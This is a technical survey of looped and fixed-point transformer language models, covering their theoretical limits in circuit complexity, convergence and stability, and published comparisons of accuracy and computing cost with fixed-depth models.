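A threshold gate reads any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when, as the input gets longer, the number of levels stays fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially. It includes adding and multiplying long numbers, counting and sorting. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) describes TC0 as the usual rough theoretical model of a neural network.

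A transformer with a fixed number of layers lies in TC0 if each of its numbers has about log n bits for an input of n tokens, roughly enough to write down a token's position. Each sublayer then consists of sums, products and comparisons of short numbers, and a threshold circuit can do each of these in a fixed number of levels. The limit on precision matters because a single number with unlimited digits could store the entire input.

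Composing permutations seems to need more than a fixed number of layers. Five objects stand in a row, each of n instructions rearranges them, and the task is to find the final order. The 120 possible rearrangements form the group S5, and the 60 that amount to an even number of swaps form the group A5. Researchers use the task to test state tracking, the ability to follow a game or a running program step by step.

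Following the instructions one by one takes n steps. Combining neighboring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains, takes seven rounds for 128 instructions. But each doubling of the list adds a round, and a fixed stack can't add layers to match.

A circuit can compose permutations of four objects by counting, because these permutations break down into a few stages within which order doesn't matter. This breakdown fails for five objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a number of levels proportional to log n.

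### Which limits are proved

A fixed-depth transformer with short numbers can therefore compose permutations of every length only if TC0 equals NC1. Complexity theorists generally expect the two classes to differ, but nobody had proved it by August 2026. The known lower bounds are weak. A threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 1/2.41ᵈ) wires to compute parity, which is whether an n-bit input has an odd number of ones, and this exponent falls quickly towards 1 as d grows. In 2019, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved that bounds of the same form would separate the two classes if they held for a problem as hard as composing permutations, with constants arbitrarily close to 1 in place of 2.41. Nobody has published an improvement on 2.41. Recent progress concerns much shallower circuits. Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* that circuits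 with two levels need nearly n³ wires to solve a specially constructed problem, which is probably far harder than anything in NC1.

Some of these limits can be proved without relying on a conjecture. A computer whose memory grows only as log n could simulate a fixed-depth transformer of this kind. Such a computer provably can't evaluate every logical formula in which each variable is bound by "for all" or "there exists", so the transformer can't either.

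The limit on permutations is also proven for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that transformers lose threshold gates when precision is constant. At fixed depth, this limits them to AC0, the class of fixed-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 can't compute parity. Composing permutations in S5 includes computing parity, because the result is an odd permutation exactly when an odd number of the permutations being composed are odd.

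All these results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For any given length, a deep enough stack can solve the task, and five well-chosen rounds of pairing are enough for 32 permutations. Trained stacks need far more layers. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mamba2 needed at least 16 layers for 32 permutations and failed on longer lists. Mamba2 is a state-space model, a recurrent network in which each new state is a linear function of the previous one, and it has similar theoretical limits to the transformer.

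### Fixed loops and growing loops

A loop that always runs the same number of times is still a fixed-depth network, so it stays inside TC0. It can, however, match a deeper stack with fewer weights. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small transformers to add up lists of three-digit numbers. On lists of 32 numbers, a three-layer model got 60.7% right, and a three-layer model that looped four times got 96.6%. Even a single layer could solve the task when it ran 12 times. On symbolic maths problems, one layer scored 24.5%, and one layer looped eight times scored 73.2%, the same as eight separate layers, so both tasks evidently needed depth more than extra weights.

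Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, analyze what changes when the number of passes grows with the input. They study an idealized transformer with hard attention, in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring token, or averages the tokens that tie for highest. They also allow padding with blank tokens, which add no information but give the model room for intermediate computation. The number of these tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input length n.

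With padding and a fixed number of layers, these transformers can solve exactly those problems in TC0 whose circuits a simple procedure can generate for each input length. Earlier work had shown only that they can't solve any others. The proof that they can solve all of these uses a logic that describes each problem with phrases like "for some position" and "for most pairs of positions". For a formula with k variables and an input of length n, the model uses nᵏ padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula at all of these tokens. To test "for some position i", an attention head computes the fraction of positions where the statement is true by averaging its truth values over all choices of i, and the model checks whether that fraction is above 1/(2n).

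Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a model whose block repeats about (log n)ᵈ times, where d is at least 1, can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class that threshold circuits solve in about (log n)ᵈ levels. They start from an earlier result that a looped transformer can decide in about log n passes whether two points in a network are connected. A path of length 2ᵏ consists of two paths of half that length, so each pass can double the length of the paths the model detects. Connectivity is a complete problem for the class NL, so about log n passes are enough for everything in NL. That includes translating any problem in TCᵈ into the task of evaluating a given circuit. The remaining passes evaluate that circuit level by level.

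About log n passes are thus enough to compose permutations, evaluate logical formulas and multiply long chains of matrices. Letting the number of passes grow with input length adds power if TC0 ≠ TC1, which is a weaker assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* proves a version for constant precision, where the loops reach ACᵈ, the counterpart of TCᵈ without threshold gates. AC1 already contains NC1. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding and looping as complementary because padding adds workspace and looping adds sequential depth.

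These are existence proofs, so they don't show that training would find such weights. The constructions can also require a lot of padding. If the padding grows as n³, a 1,000-token input needs a billion padding tokens. Softmax attention also approximates hard attention only up to some sequence length.

In these theorems, the number of passes depends only on the length of the input, and the updates don't have to reach a fixed point. The extra power comes from running more passes on longer inputs, not from convergence.

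### A uniform contraction is a fixed stack

Suppose instead that the loop has the strictest guarantee, a single contraction factor c that holds for every input of every length. By the contraction theorem, K passes then leave at most a fraction cᴷ of the starting error. Guaranteeing a millionfold reduction takes at least ln(1,000,000)/ln(1/c) passes, which is 20 for c = 0.5, 132 for c = 0.9 and 1,375 for c = 0.99. This number does not depend on the input or its length.

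One could therefore replace the loop with a stack of K identical blocks and no convergence test. For inputs of any length, the stack would reduce the distance to the fixed point to at most a millionth of its starting value. If differences that small don't affect the output layer's result, the stack and the loop give the same answers. The loop is then equivalent to a fixed-depth network, so it can't compose sequences of permutations of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

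Without the condition on the output layer, a uniform contraction could use very small differences in its output to do the work of a loop with log n passes, which may be enough to compose permutations. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the difference between "no position" and "one position" is 1/n. A contraction needs a number of passes proportional to log n to resolve such differences, or about one more for each doubling of the length when c = 0.5. Its answers would then depend on differences that vanish as the input grows, which is a poor basis for robustness.

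Convergence alone does not impose the limit. For example, a loop can store at each position i a guess at the order of the objects after the first i instructions. Each pass replaces that guess with the one from position i − 1, rearranged by instruction i. After k passes the first k positions are correct, so after n passes they all are, and further passes change nothing. This loop has a single fixed point, reaches it from any starting guesses, and solves the problem at every length.

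The update isn't a contraction in the usual sense, because each pass moves an error one position to the right without shrinking it. The local test, which uses the spectral radius of the Jacobian, does not detect this. The new state at each position depends only on the state one position earlier, so every eigenvalue is 0 and the spectral radius is as small as it can be, but 128 instructions still take 128 passes.

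The loop does become a contraction under a suitable distance, by Bessaga's converse of Banach's theorem. Suppose the distance weights an error at position i by 0.5ⁱ. Moving an error one place to the right then halves its weight, so c is 0.5 at every length. But an error at position 128 has a weight of only 2⁻¹²⁸, and the last answer isn't certain to be right until the distance has fallen below that, which again takes 128 passes. Longer inputs need a smaller distance, and therefore more passes, even though c stays the same.

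### Slower convergence where the answer is steep

Apart from that loophole of ever finer precision, the extra power of a convergent loop has to come from convergence that slows down on longer or harder inputs. The closest published result concerns how steeply the answer changes with the input, rather than the input's length. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, let the contraction factor vary from one input to another. Their opening example computes 1/x without dividing. For x between 0 and 1, the update

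y ← y − η(xy − 1)

has the fixed point 1/x and the contraction factor 1 − ηx. The table uses η = 0.5.

| x | Fixed point | Contraction factor | Passes to shrink the error a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 2,757 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 27,625 |

For any fixed y, a small change in x changes the update only slightly. But as x approaches 0, the fixed point grows without limit, and the number of passes needed to reach it also grows.

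Liu and colleagues generalize this example. They call an update regular if it meets two conditions. For a fixed state, it must be Lipschitz in the input, with a constant that may grow in proportion to the size of the state. For a fixed input, it must be a contraction in the state, with a factor that varies continuously with the input and may come arbitrarily close to 1. They prove that the fixed points of regular updates on a bounded domain are exactly the locally Lipschitz functions, whose slopes can grow without bound near the edge of the domain, as the slope of 1/x does near 0. Their proof also shows that the slope of the fixed point can grow without bound only where the contraction factor approaches 1.

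A loop loses this advantage if one contraction factor c below 1 covers every input. The fixed points then stay bounded, and a single Lipschitz constant for the whole domain limits how far they move when the input changes. Within this theory, a loop therefore gains its additional functions only by allowing slower convergence. Liu and colleagues advise against forcing one Lipschitz limit on the fixed point, which designers of certified equilibrium networks do.

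The theorem measures simplicity by smoothness and not by the amount of computation. To show that a suitable update exists for a target function F, the proof uses

y ← (1 − ε(x))y + ε(x)F(x),

where the step ε(x) becomes small wherever F is steep. This update is smooth, but it contains F, so computing it is about as hard as computing the answer directly. The example of 1/x is more impressive because its update really is simpler than division, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that other functions have such a shortcut. It also concerns inputs of a fixed size, so it doesn't settle what happens as sequences grow.

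Liu and colleagues estimated the steepness of trained models by dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. In one image-deblurring model, the largest ratio rose from 0.14 after one pass to about 5 at convergence, while the images improved. In a model of fluid flow, it rose from 23 to 367 as the error fell.

They also tested the looped language model Huginn on 200 pairs of prompts that differ in one or two words. In one pair, the first prompt asked for the difference between charge and voltage, and the second for the difference between charge and pay. After two loops, Huginn repeated the prompts. After eight, it gave a physics definition for the first and a finance definition for the second. Across all the pairs, the ratio of the change in output to the change in prompt, measured in edited characters, rose from about 29 at two loops to 52 at 16. This is weak support for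 the theory, since any model that moves from repeating its prompt to answering it would show a similar rise.

### Composing permutations with a loop that settles

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* tests FPRM and TRM on composing a list of permutations to find the final order. Both models trained on lists of up to 32 permutations and were tested on lists of 128. A random guess would be right 1.7% of the time on A5 and 0.8% on S5. The table gives averages over three training runs.

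| Model | A5 | S5 | Iterations at length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 45.8% | 39.4% | 320, fixed |
| TRM with convolution | 91.4% | 97.2% | 320, fixed |
| TRM with convolution and trained halting | 65.3% | 96.2% | varies |
| FPRM | 98.1% | 98.8% | about 120 (A5) and 140 (S5) |

The wide gap between the first and last rows comes mostly from FPRM's short causal convolution, not from its fixed points. The convolution mixes each token with the few tokens just before it, using the same weights at every position. This suits the task very well, because the order after each instruction depends only on the previous order and the current instruction. The second row is the fair comparison, and there FPRM's lead falls to 6.7 points on A5 and 1.6 on S5. The S5 lead is smaller than the variation between training runs. The remaining lead could also come from FPRM's pre-norm layers and scaled residual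 connections.

The halting test makes a clearer difference. FPRM uses fewer than half as many iterations as TRM, and it uses more on longer lists. The trained halting module also uses more computation on longer A5 lists, but it lowers TRM's accuracy by 26 points. On S5 the module preserves accuracy but uses much more computation than FPRM, and in most training runs it never learned to stop early.

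For a uniform contraction, the number of iterations would stay below some fixed limit at every length. In tests of up to 128 permutations, FPRM's iterations have risen with the length of the list, as the argument about slower convergence requires, though these tests can't rule out a higher limit. At 128 permutations it uses roughly one iteration per permutation, about what a left-to-right scan would need. In a separate test, Movahedi and colleagues trained looped transformers on lists of 8 to 512 permutations, with one layer application per permutation. Only the design with pre-norm and scaled residuals consistently solved lists as long as its depth allowed.

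Pairing would need only seven rounds for 128 permutations, so the trained loop is far from the best algorithm. Movahedi and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees looped models will learn the fast algorithm.

Schöne and colleagues found the same pattern in a different architecture. They turned Mamba2 into an implicit model by feeding its output back in until it settles. They prove that at the fixed point each hidden state is a non-linear function of the previous one, as in a classical recurrent network, which removes the linearity behind Mamba2's theoretical limits. After training on lists of 32 permutations from S5, the implicit version handled lists of up to 128 by iterating longer. They hypothesize, but have not proved, that such models can learn to recognize every regular language, which means solving any problem a finite-state machine can solve.

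Another experiment used sequences of 256 tokens that mixed hard tokens, which were permutations from A5, with easy ones. Each training sequence had about 26 hard tokens, and each test sequence had 128. Models trained with at most eight iterations still solved the test sequences when run until they converged, so the step they had learned kept working when repeated far more often than in training. Ordinary Mamba2 models did no better than chance.

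### Why nobody can say in advance when it will stop

In all these cases, the model uses convergence as its signal to stop. Many algorithms have such a signal built in, because another step changes nothing once they finish. For example, once a shortest-path algorithm has found the shortest paths, more rounds leave them unchanged. Labovich argues that only a fixed point makes it safe to run a loop for any number of passes.

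*The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (Georgiev, Liò and Buffelli, 2024) trained graph neural networks, which pass messages between neighbouring points of a graph, to imitate classical algorithms by solving for the settled state. Training used 8 to 16 elements and testing used 64. On sorting, the equilibrium model scored 85.3%, compared with 63.2% for the same network run step by step. On three graph problems, the two scored within about a point of each other. A looser stopping rule cut the equilibrium model's time to sort a list from 1.46 seconds to 0.05 without losing accuracy.

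Information needs a minimum number of passes to cross the input, as with convolutions on large images. Georgiev and colleagues point out that in their networks information moves only one link per pass, so the minimum grows with the width of the graph.

A maximum number of passes is much harder to find. For a uniform contraction it follows from c, and for the left-to-right scan it is n, because the algorithm is known. A trained block has no known uniform c and no known algorithm. Its contraction factor for a given input depends on the states the run will visit, which are known only by doing the run. Finite precision always gives a crude limit. A state of 110,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 2¹⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so a loop that hasn't converged after that many passes never will.

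No general formula can replace this limit with a practical one. A transformer block can carry out one step of a simple computer that uses the token vectors as its memory. Suppose this computer freezes if the answer to its problem is yes and otherwise cycles forever. Predicting whether the loop will settle then requires solving the problem. If the memory grows polynomially with the input's length, the problem can be to decide whether a formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true, which no fixed-depth transformer with short numbers can do for every formula. So no such transformer can predict for every loop whether it will settle, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

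A designer can set a cap that grows with the input, such as a multiple of log n. This returns to Merrill and Sabharwal's growing loops, whose running time is known in advance, but it cuts off any input that needs more passes than the cap allows. In Sudoku, length can't guide the cap, because every grid has 81 cells. FPRM had not halted on its hardest puzzles after 10,000 layer applications, so Movahedi and colleagues left them out of one comparison. Someone watching such a run can't tell whether it needs more passes or will never settle.

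## Whether trained looped language models settle

No general method can predict whether a loop will settle, but anyone can run a trained model past its usual number of loops and measure whether its state stops changing. Developers of looped language models mostly don't train them to converge. They fix the number of loops, or draw it at random during training, and minimize the error in predicting the next word after that many loops, so any settling is a by-product.

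### Four models

Most of the measurements come from four models, all small by current standards. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, which starts each run from a random state. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which loops all its layers and computes a prediction after every loop. The retrofitted Llama is Meta's Llama 3.2, which Sean McLeish and colleagues converted to loop its middle layers. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) presented models designed around a stability condition.

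| Model | Parameters | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Input injection | Normalizes the running state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5B | 2, 4, 2 | random, mean 32 | yes | after every sublayer |
| Ouro | 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 8 at first, then 4 | no | after every loop |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1B | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | no |
| Parcae | 0.77B | 6, 6, 6 | random, mean 8 | yes | no |

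Injection and normalization did not guarantee a successful training run. Huginn's first large run added the input to the state on every pass, but the vectors of different tokens soon became almost perfectly correlated, the collapse that theory predicts for repeated attention. A second run, with pre-norm layers and a learned injection matrix, recovered from the collapse, but its perplexity was the same after one loop as after 32 because, after training, its block's output did not depend on the incoming state. Such a block reaches its fixed point in one pass, so the run converged but gained nothing from looping. Only the third run, with normalization before and after each sublayer and a lower learning rate, benefited from looping.

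Ouro's developers began with eight loops and saw spikes in the loss. They cut the number to four after 3 trillion of the 7.7 trillion training tokens.

### Running on to loop 128

Blayney and colleagues ran all four models for 128 loops on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, each followed by its worked solution. They treated the state after loop 128 as an approximate fixed point and measured how far the state after each earlier loop was from it. Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae came close to it within a few loops and stayed there, but Ouro kept drifting.

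The distance to the state at loop 128 is always zero at loop 128, even if the state is still changing. The evidence for settling is therefore that the distance becomes small early and stays small.

In Ouro, a trained looped model, the residual (the change in state from one loop to the next) keeps shrinking, down to a low level, but the state never stops drifting. A small residual therefore doesn't show that the state has settled. Steps of size 1/k, for example, shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The residual can still be a useful signal for when to stop looping. Zhu and colleagues halted Ouro when the state changed by less than a threshold. With an average of two to three loops, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, came within one or two points of its score with a trained exit gate.

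#### A fixed point for every layer

When a looped block settles, each layer in it has its own fixed point. Suppose the block applies layer A and then layer B, and has settled at z, so that B(A(z)) = z. Applying A to both sides gives A(B(A(z))) = A(z), so the state between the layers, A(z), is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. The same argument works for any number of layers. Plots of the retrofitted Llama's state show this pattern, with later loops retracing the same closed path.

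The attention weights settle too. Blayney and colleagues prove that, from one loop to the next, a layer's attention matrix changes by at most

Bκ/√d × (change in the layer's input),

where B bounds the size of the input, κ is the norm of the product of the query and key matrices, and d is the length of a query. Over the first eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to the same layer's pattern in other loops, even in Ouro. At later loops, Ouro's patterns drifted.

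The layers' roles can be compared using a mixing score, which is 0 if a token puts all its attention on one token and 1 if it spreads its attention evenly. In the retrofitted Llama and in Parcae, the scores rise and fall across each loop much as they do across a comparable ordinary transformer, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.81. The correlation is 0.47 for Ouro and negative for Huginn. So in the first two models, each loop roughly repeats the work that a whole stack does once. Looping can still improve the state. When Blayney and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Huginn's state to answer school science questions, accuracy rose for about ten loops and then levelled off.

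### Tokens that never settle

Geiping and colleagues noticed that not every token's state converges in Huginn. Some states circle in "orbits", such as the one for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, and others, called "sliders", drift steadily in one direction. Runs from different random starts showed the same orbits and drifts, so Huginn can be path-independent, meaning it behaves the same way from every start, without having a fixed point for every token.

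Blayney and colleagues counted these cases over the whole GSM8K test set.

| Model and prompt | Tokens that don't settle | Problems with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, no system prompt | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Huginn, long prompt describing a persona | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Huginn, padding tokens of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |
| Retrofitted Llama, no system prompt | 0.00% | 0.08% |

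The content of the prompt matters as well as its length, since the persona prompt produced more orbits than meaningless padding did.

These percentages depend on a generous test. A token counts as settled if the cosine similarity between its state after each loop and its final state is at least 0.95 in at least 90% of loops. This allows an angle of up to about 18°, so a token that circles within a narrow cone counts as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the absolute numbers vary a lot with them, although orbits and sliders were rare under every setting they tried.

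In one example from Geiping and colleagues, the key word of a question took especially long to settle. When they stopped looping on each token once its predicted word probabilities had almost stopped changing, Huginn's score on a conversation benchmark fell only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. Longer prompts can need more loops. On hard science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

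### Parcae's stability condition

Prairie and colleagues wanted to know why looped models so often diverge in training. They write one pass of a pre-norm loop as

h ← Ah + Be + R(h, e),

where h is the state, e is the injected input, A and B are again the matrices of the injection step, and R is everything the attention and feed-forward sublayers add.

Without R, the update is linear, and the starting state contributes Aᵗh₀ after t passes. If the spectral radius of A is below 1, this contribution fades and the state converges to (I − A)⁻¹Be. If the spectral radius is above 1, almost every run grows without limit. With plain addition, A is the identity, and each pass adds the same vector Be to the linear state. If the injection matrix is learned, the spectral radius of A can end up above or below 1.

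In pre-norm loops trained at five learning rates, only the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or above. A rising radius could be a symptom of divergence, but a second experiment suggests that it is at least part of the cause. A 140-million-parameter loop that diverged without any constraint trained successfully once A was constrained.

The constraint makes A diagonal and sets each entry to

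exp(−Δ × exp(a)),

where a is a learned number and Δ is a learned positive step size. The result lies between 0 and 1 whatever value a takes. With a = 0 and Δ = 0.1, for example, it is 0.905, so that part of the old state loses about a tenth of its size on every pass. The unconstrained loop trained only at the lowest of the five learning rates, and a version that normalized the state trained at the lowest two. Parcae trained at all five.

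Two further changes dealt with spikes in the loss. One normalizes the input before injection. The other draws a separate number of loops for each text in a batch, instead of one for the whole batch. This second change also made the models much better at low loop counts, cutting the perplexity of a 350-million-parameter Parcae after a single loop from 168 to 18.

#### What the linear analysis leaves out

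The analysis drops R, which contains the whole transformer. The condition on A still guarantees something about the full model. In a pre-norm loop with fixed weights, R can't exceed some length C. If the largest entry of the diagonal matrix A is ρ, the length of the state therefore ends up at most

(‖Be‖ + C)/(1 − ρ).

Like FPRM's bound on its state, this limit still allows cycles. The one-number update z ← 0.5z − 3 tanh(z) has a linear part of 0.5, well within the limit, yet from almost any start it ends up alternating between about 1.9 and −1.9. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained pre-norm transformers with injection that looped 16 layers, and some also oscillated instead of reaching a fixed point.

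A spectral radius of 1 or more doesn't prove that a loop will diverge, either. The update z ← 1.1z − 0.5 tanh(z) settles at 0 from any start between about −5 and 5, because the second term shrinks the state more than the first expands it. From starts farther out, it grows without bound. So in a full model, a radius below 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for settling.

The analysis also doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalize the running state. It does apply to the retrofitted models, whose developers left A unconstrained. Blayney and colleagues measured the spectral radius of A after training and found 0.48 for the converted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 for two similar conversions.

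### Shrinking what each loop adds

R itself also causes growth. In an ordinary stack, the layers have different weights, and at the start of training their additions point in nearly unrelated directions. The sum of N such additions is about √N times as long as one of them. A loop uses the same weights every time, so its additions tend to point the same way, and their sum grows in proportion to N. After 64 loops, the sum is about 64 times as long as one addition, compared with 8 times for 64 separate blocks.

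In *Loop-μP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply each sublayer's output by a factor before adding it to the state, and work out how this factor should shrink as N grows. For a stack it can shrink as 1/√N, but for a loop it has to shrink as 1/N, or the state grows with the number of loops. The factor also controls how much a training step changes the output. A change to the shared weights acts in all N loops, so its effect on the output is about N times the factor. With a factor of 1/N, this effect doesn't grow with N, and the best learning rate no longer depends on N. They prove that 1/N is the only suitable choice for linear networks with a simple optimizer, and justify it for transformers under further assumptions.

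The experiments support the rule. They used loops of 12, 24 and 48 layers with one to eight passes, up to 384 layer applications. With the 1/N factor, the same base learning rate was best every time. Without it, the best rate for the 12-layer loop fell by 40% between one pass and eight, and high rates made runs with four or more passes diverge. After training, the additions from different passes still mostly pointed in similar directions.

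This rule stabilizes training, but it does not make the state settle. With a factor of 1/N, doubling N halves each step and leaves the total distance about the same. If a state moves by its own length over 64 equal steps, each step changes it by about 1.6%. It would pass a residual test with a 2% threshold from the first loop, even though it does not slow down.

The factor also depends on the number of loops planned for training. If a model trained with eight loops runs for 128 and the additions keep pointing the same way, the state would move 16 times as far as in training. Parcae instead shrinks the old state at each loop, which limits the state's length for any number of loops.

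### Loops beyond the training depth

#### A controlled test

Blayney and colleagues tested whether stability determines what happens when a model runs more loops than it did in training. They took the 140-million-parameter Parcae design and replaced A with a single number ρ, which multiplies the whole old state on each pass. They trained models with ρ fixed at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, plus one with Parcae's usual learned A. The number of loops in training varied at random around 8 and never exceeded 16.

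At ρ = 1, the state kept growing when the model ran for more loops than the training range, and perplexity got worse. In the stable models, the size of the state and the perplexity both stayed steady. At ρ = 0.25, the layers' mixing scores stayed close to their loop 16 values through loop 128, while at ρ = 1 they drifted far away.

If every pass added the same vector v, the state would approach v/(1 − ρ), which is about 1.3v for ρ = 0.25 and 4v for ρ = 0.75. For ρ = 1 it would have no limit. The experiment is small, and ρ also changes how much a model can carry over from earlier loops. But little else differs between the models, so the experiment is better evidence than a comparison of finished models. It shows that extra loops do no harm when a model is stable, but not that they improve its results.

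#### Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama

Huginn's scores stay level or improve when it runs for more than 32 loops, but 64 loops is still within its training range, since the published formula for drawing loop counts implies that a few per cent of training steps ran for longer. Geiping and colleagues report 47.2% on GSM8K at 64 loops, compared with 42.1% at 32, but the higher score comes from a version with averaged weights, so the extra loops may not explain the improvement. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) separately tested Huginn on GSM8K with written reasoning suppressed, and adding loops did not bring its accuracy close to the level reached with written reasoning.

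Prairie and colleagues found that Parcae's gains from extra loops level off near the average number of loops used in training. Doubling the loops of the 350-million-parameter model from 8 to 16 left its perplexity at about 10.1. Models trained with more loops approach their best loss more slowly, so they need more loops at inference to get the benefit.

The retrofitted Llama's layers keep the same roles at every loop count that Blayney and colleagues tried. This suggests that extra loops don't harm the model, but the evidence is about its internals, not its scores.

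#### Ouro

Extra loops make Ouro worse. The table shows scores in per cent. The "Thinking" versions had further training on written reasoning, and OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition problems.

| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 (trained) | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
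| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

The base models lose two or three points between four loops and eight, while the larger Thinking model loses about half its score. A long written solution gives small errors many chances to compound, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Thinking model also writes long solutions and loses only about five points on OlympiadBench. Zhu and colleagues report that harmful answers, by contrast, keep decreasing beyond four loops, but a model that is getting worse at answering in general might also give fewer harmful answers.

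Ouro differs from the other three models in two ways that could explain its decline. It has no input injection, and it was trained with a set number of loops instead of a random one. But such a decline can have other causes, since the ρ = 1 model had injection and a random number of loops and still got worse beyond its training depth. Loops five to eight were also not entirely new to Ouro, because it had run eight loops for its first 3 trillion tokens.

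## Accuracy and computing cost against fixed-depth language models

Each extra loop costs time and memory even if it doesn't improve the answer, so the case for looping depends on what a stack could do with the same resources. Researchers hold different things equal when they compare the two:

- At equal parameters, and usually on the same training text, both models need the same memory for their weights, but the looped model does more arithmetic.
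- At equal compute, both perform the same number of operations, so the stack can have more weights or train on more text.
- At equal latency, both take the same time to respond.

The 770-million-parameter Parcae has 18 layers and runs the middle six eight times, which makes 6 + 48 + 6 = 60 layer applications. A fixed-depth model with the same number of parameters applies 18 layers, so Parcae does about 3.3 times as much arithmetic per token.

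### Equal parameters

The first deep equilibrium transformer, from 2019, predicted WikiText-103 text about as well as ordinary transformers of its size and needed far less training memory. But it took about three times as long to train, or 1.5 times as long with the later Jacobian penalty, so it made sense mainly for people who were short of memory.

Prairie and colleagues, like Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, compare models at equal parameters and equal data. Both groups train on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and report identical figures for the transformer and Parcae baselines. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and Core and Core-Extended average the scores on two sets of standard tests. Lower perplexity is better.

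| Size | Model | Core | Core-Extended | Perplexity | Lambada perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | Transformer | 13.00 | 8.80 | 21.48 | 127.39 |
| 140M | Parcae | 14.04 | 9.67 | 19.06 | 80.64 |
| 140M | Attractor Model | 14.59 | 10.03 | 18.30 | 68.02 |
| 370M | Transformer | 17.46 | 11.71 | 15.79 | 40.77 |
| 370M | Parcae | 20.00 | 12.75 | 14.49 | 32.74 |
| 370M | Attractor Model | 20.24 | 12.64 | 14.03 | 27.14 |
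| 770M | Transformer | 22.42 | 14.20 | 13.08 | 22.37 |
| 770M | Parcae | 25.07 | 15.19 | 12.49 | 19.71 |
| 770M | Attractor Model | 26.83 | 15.42 | 12.09 | 15.21 |
| 1.3B | Transformer | 25.45 | 15.90 | 11.95 | 17.26 |
| 1.3B | Parcae | 28.44 | 17.08 | 11.42 | 14.71 |

At every size, both looped designs beat the transformer with the same number of weights. Their advantage in perplexity shrinks as the models grow, from 15% to 8% for the Attractor Models and from 11% to 4% for Parcae, while their advantage on Core mostly grows. These opposing trends make it hard to predict how models a hundred times larger would compare.

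Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad write that their 770-million-parameter model outperforms a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens, which is true on Lambada and Core. The transformer has lower perplexity on ordinary held-out text, 11.95 against 12.09, and a higher Core-Extended score, though the Core-Extended gap of 0.5 is no larger than the reported uncertainty. Their comparison leaves out the 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae, which does better than that transformer on all four measures.

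Parcae needs fewer weights than a transformer of similar accuracy, but it does more arithmetic. The 770-million-parameter Parcae scores 25.07 on Core, nearly matching the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer's 25.45. It applies layers 3.3 times as often as a stack of its own size, so it does roughly twice as much arithmetic per generated token as the larger transformer. Prairie and colleagues accurately describe the result as parameter efficiency, which is useful on phones and other devices with little memory.

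Attractor Models need 25–31% less training compute than Parcae, another looped model, because the solver usually converges before it reaches its cap and the one-step gradient needs only one backward pass through the refining block. Parcae backpropagates through four of its eight loops. If a backward pass through a layer takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, training Parcae takes about 2.4 times as much arithmetic as training a fixed-depth transformer of the same size on the same text. An Attractor Model would take about 1.7 or 1.8 times as much as the transformer.

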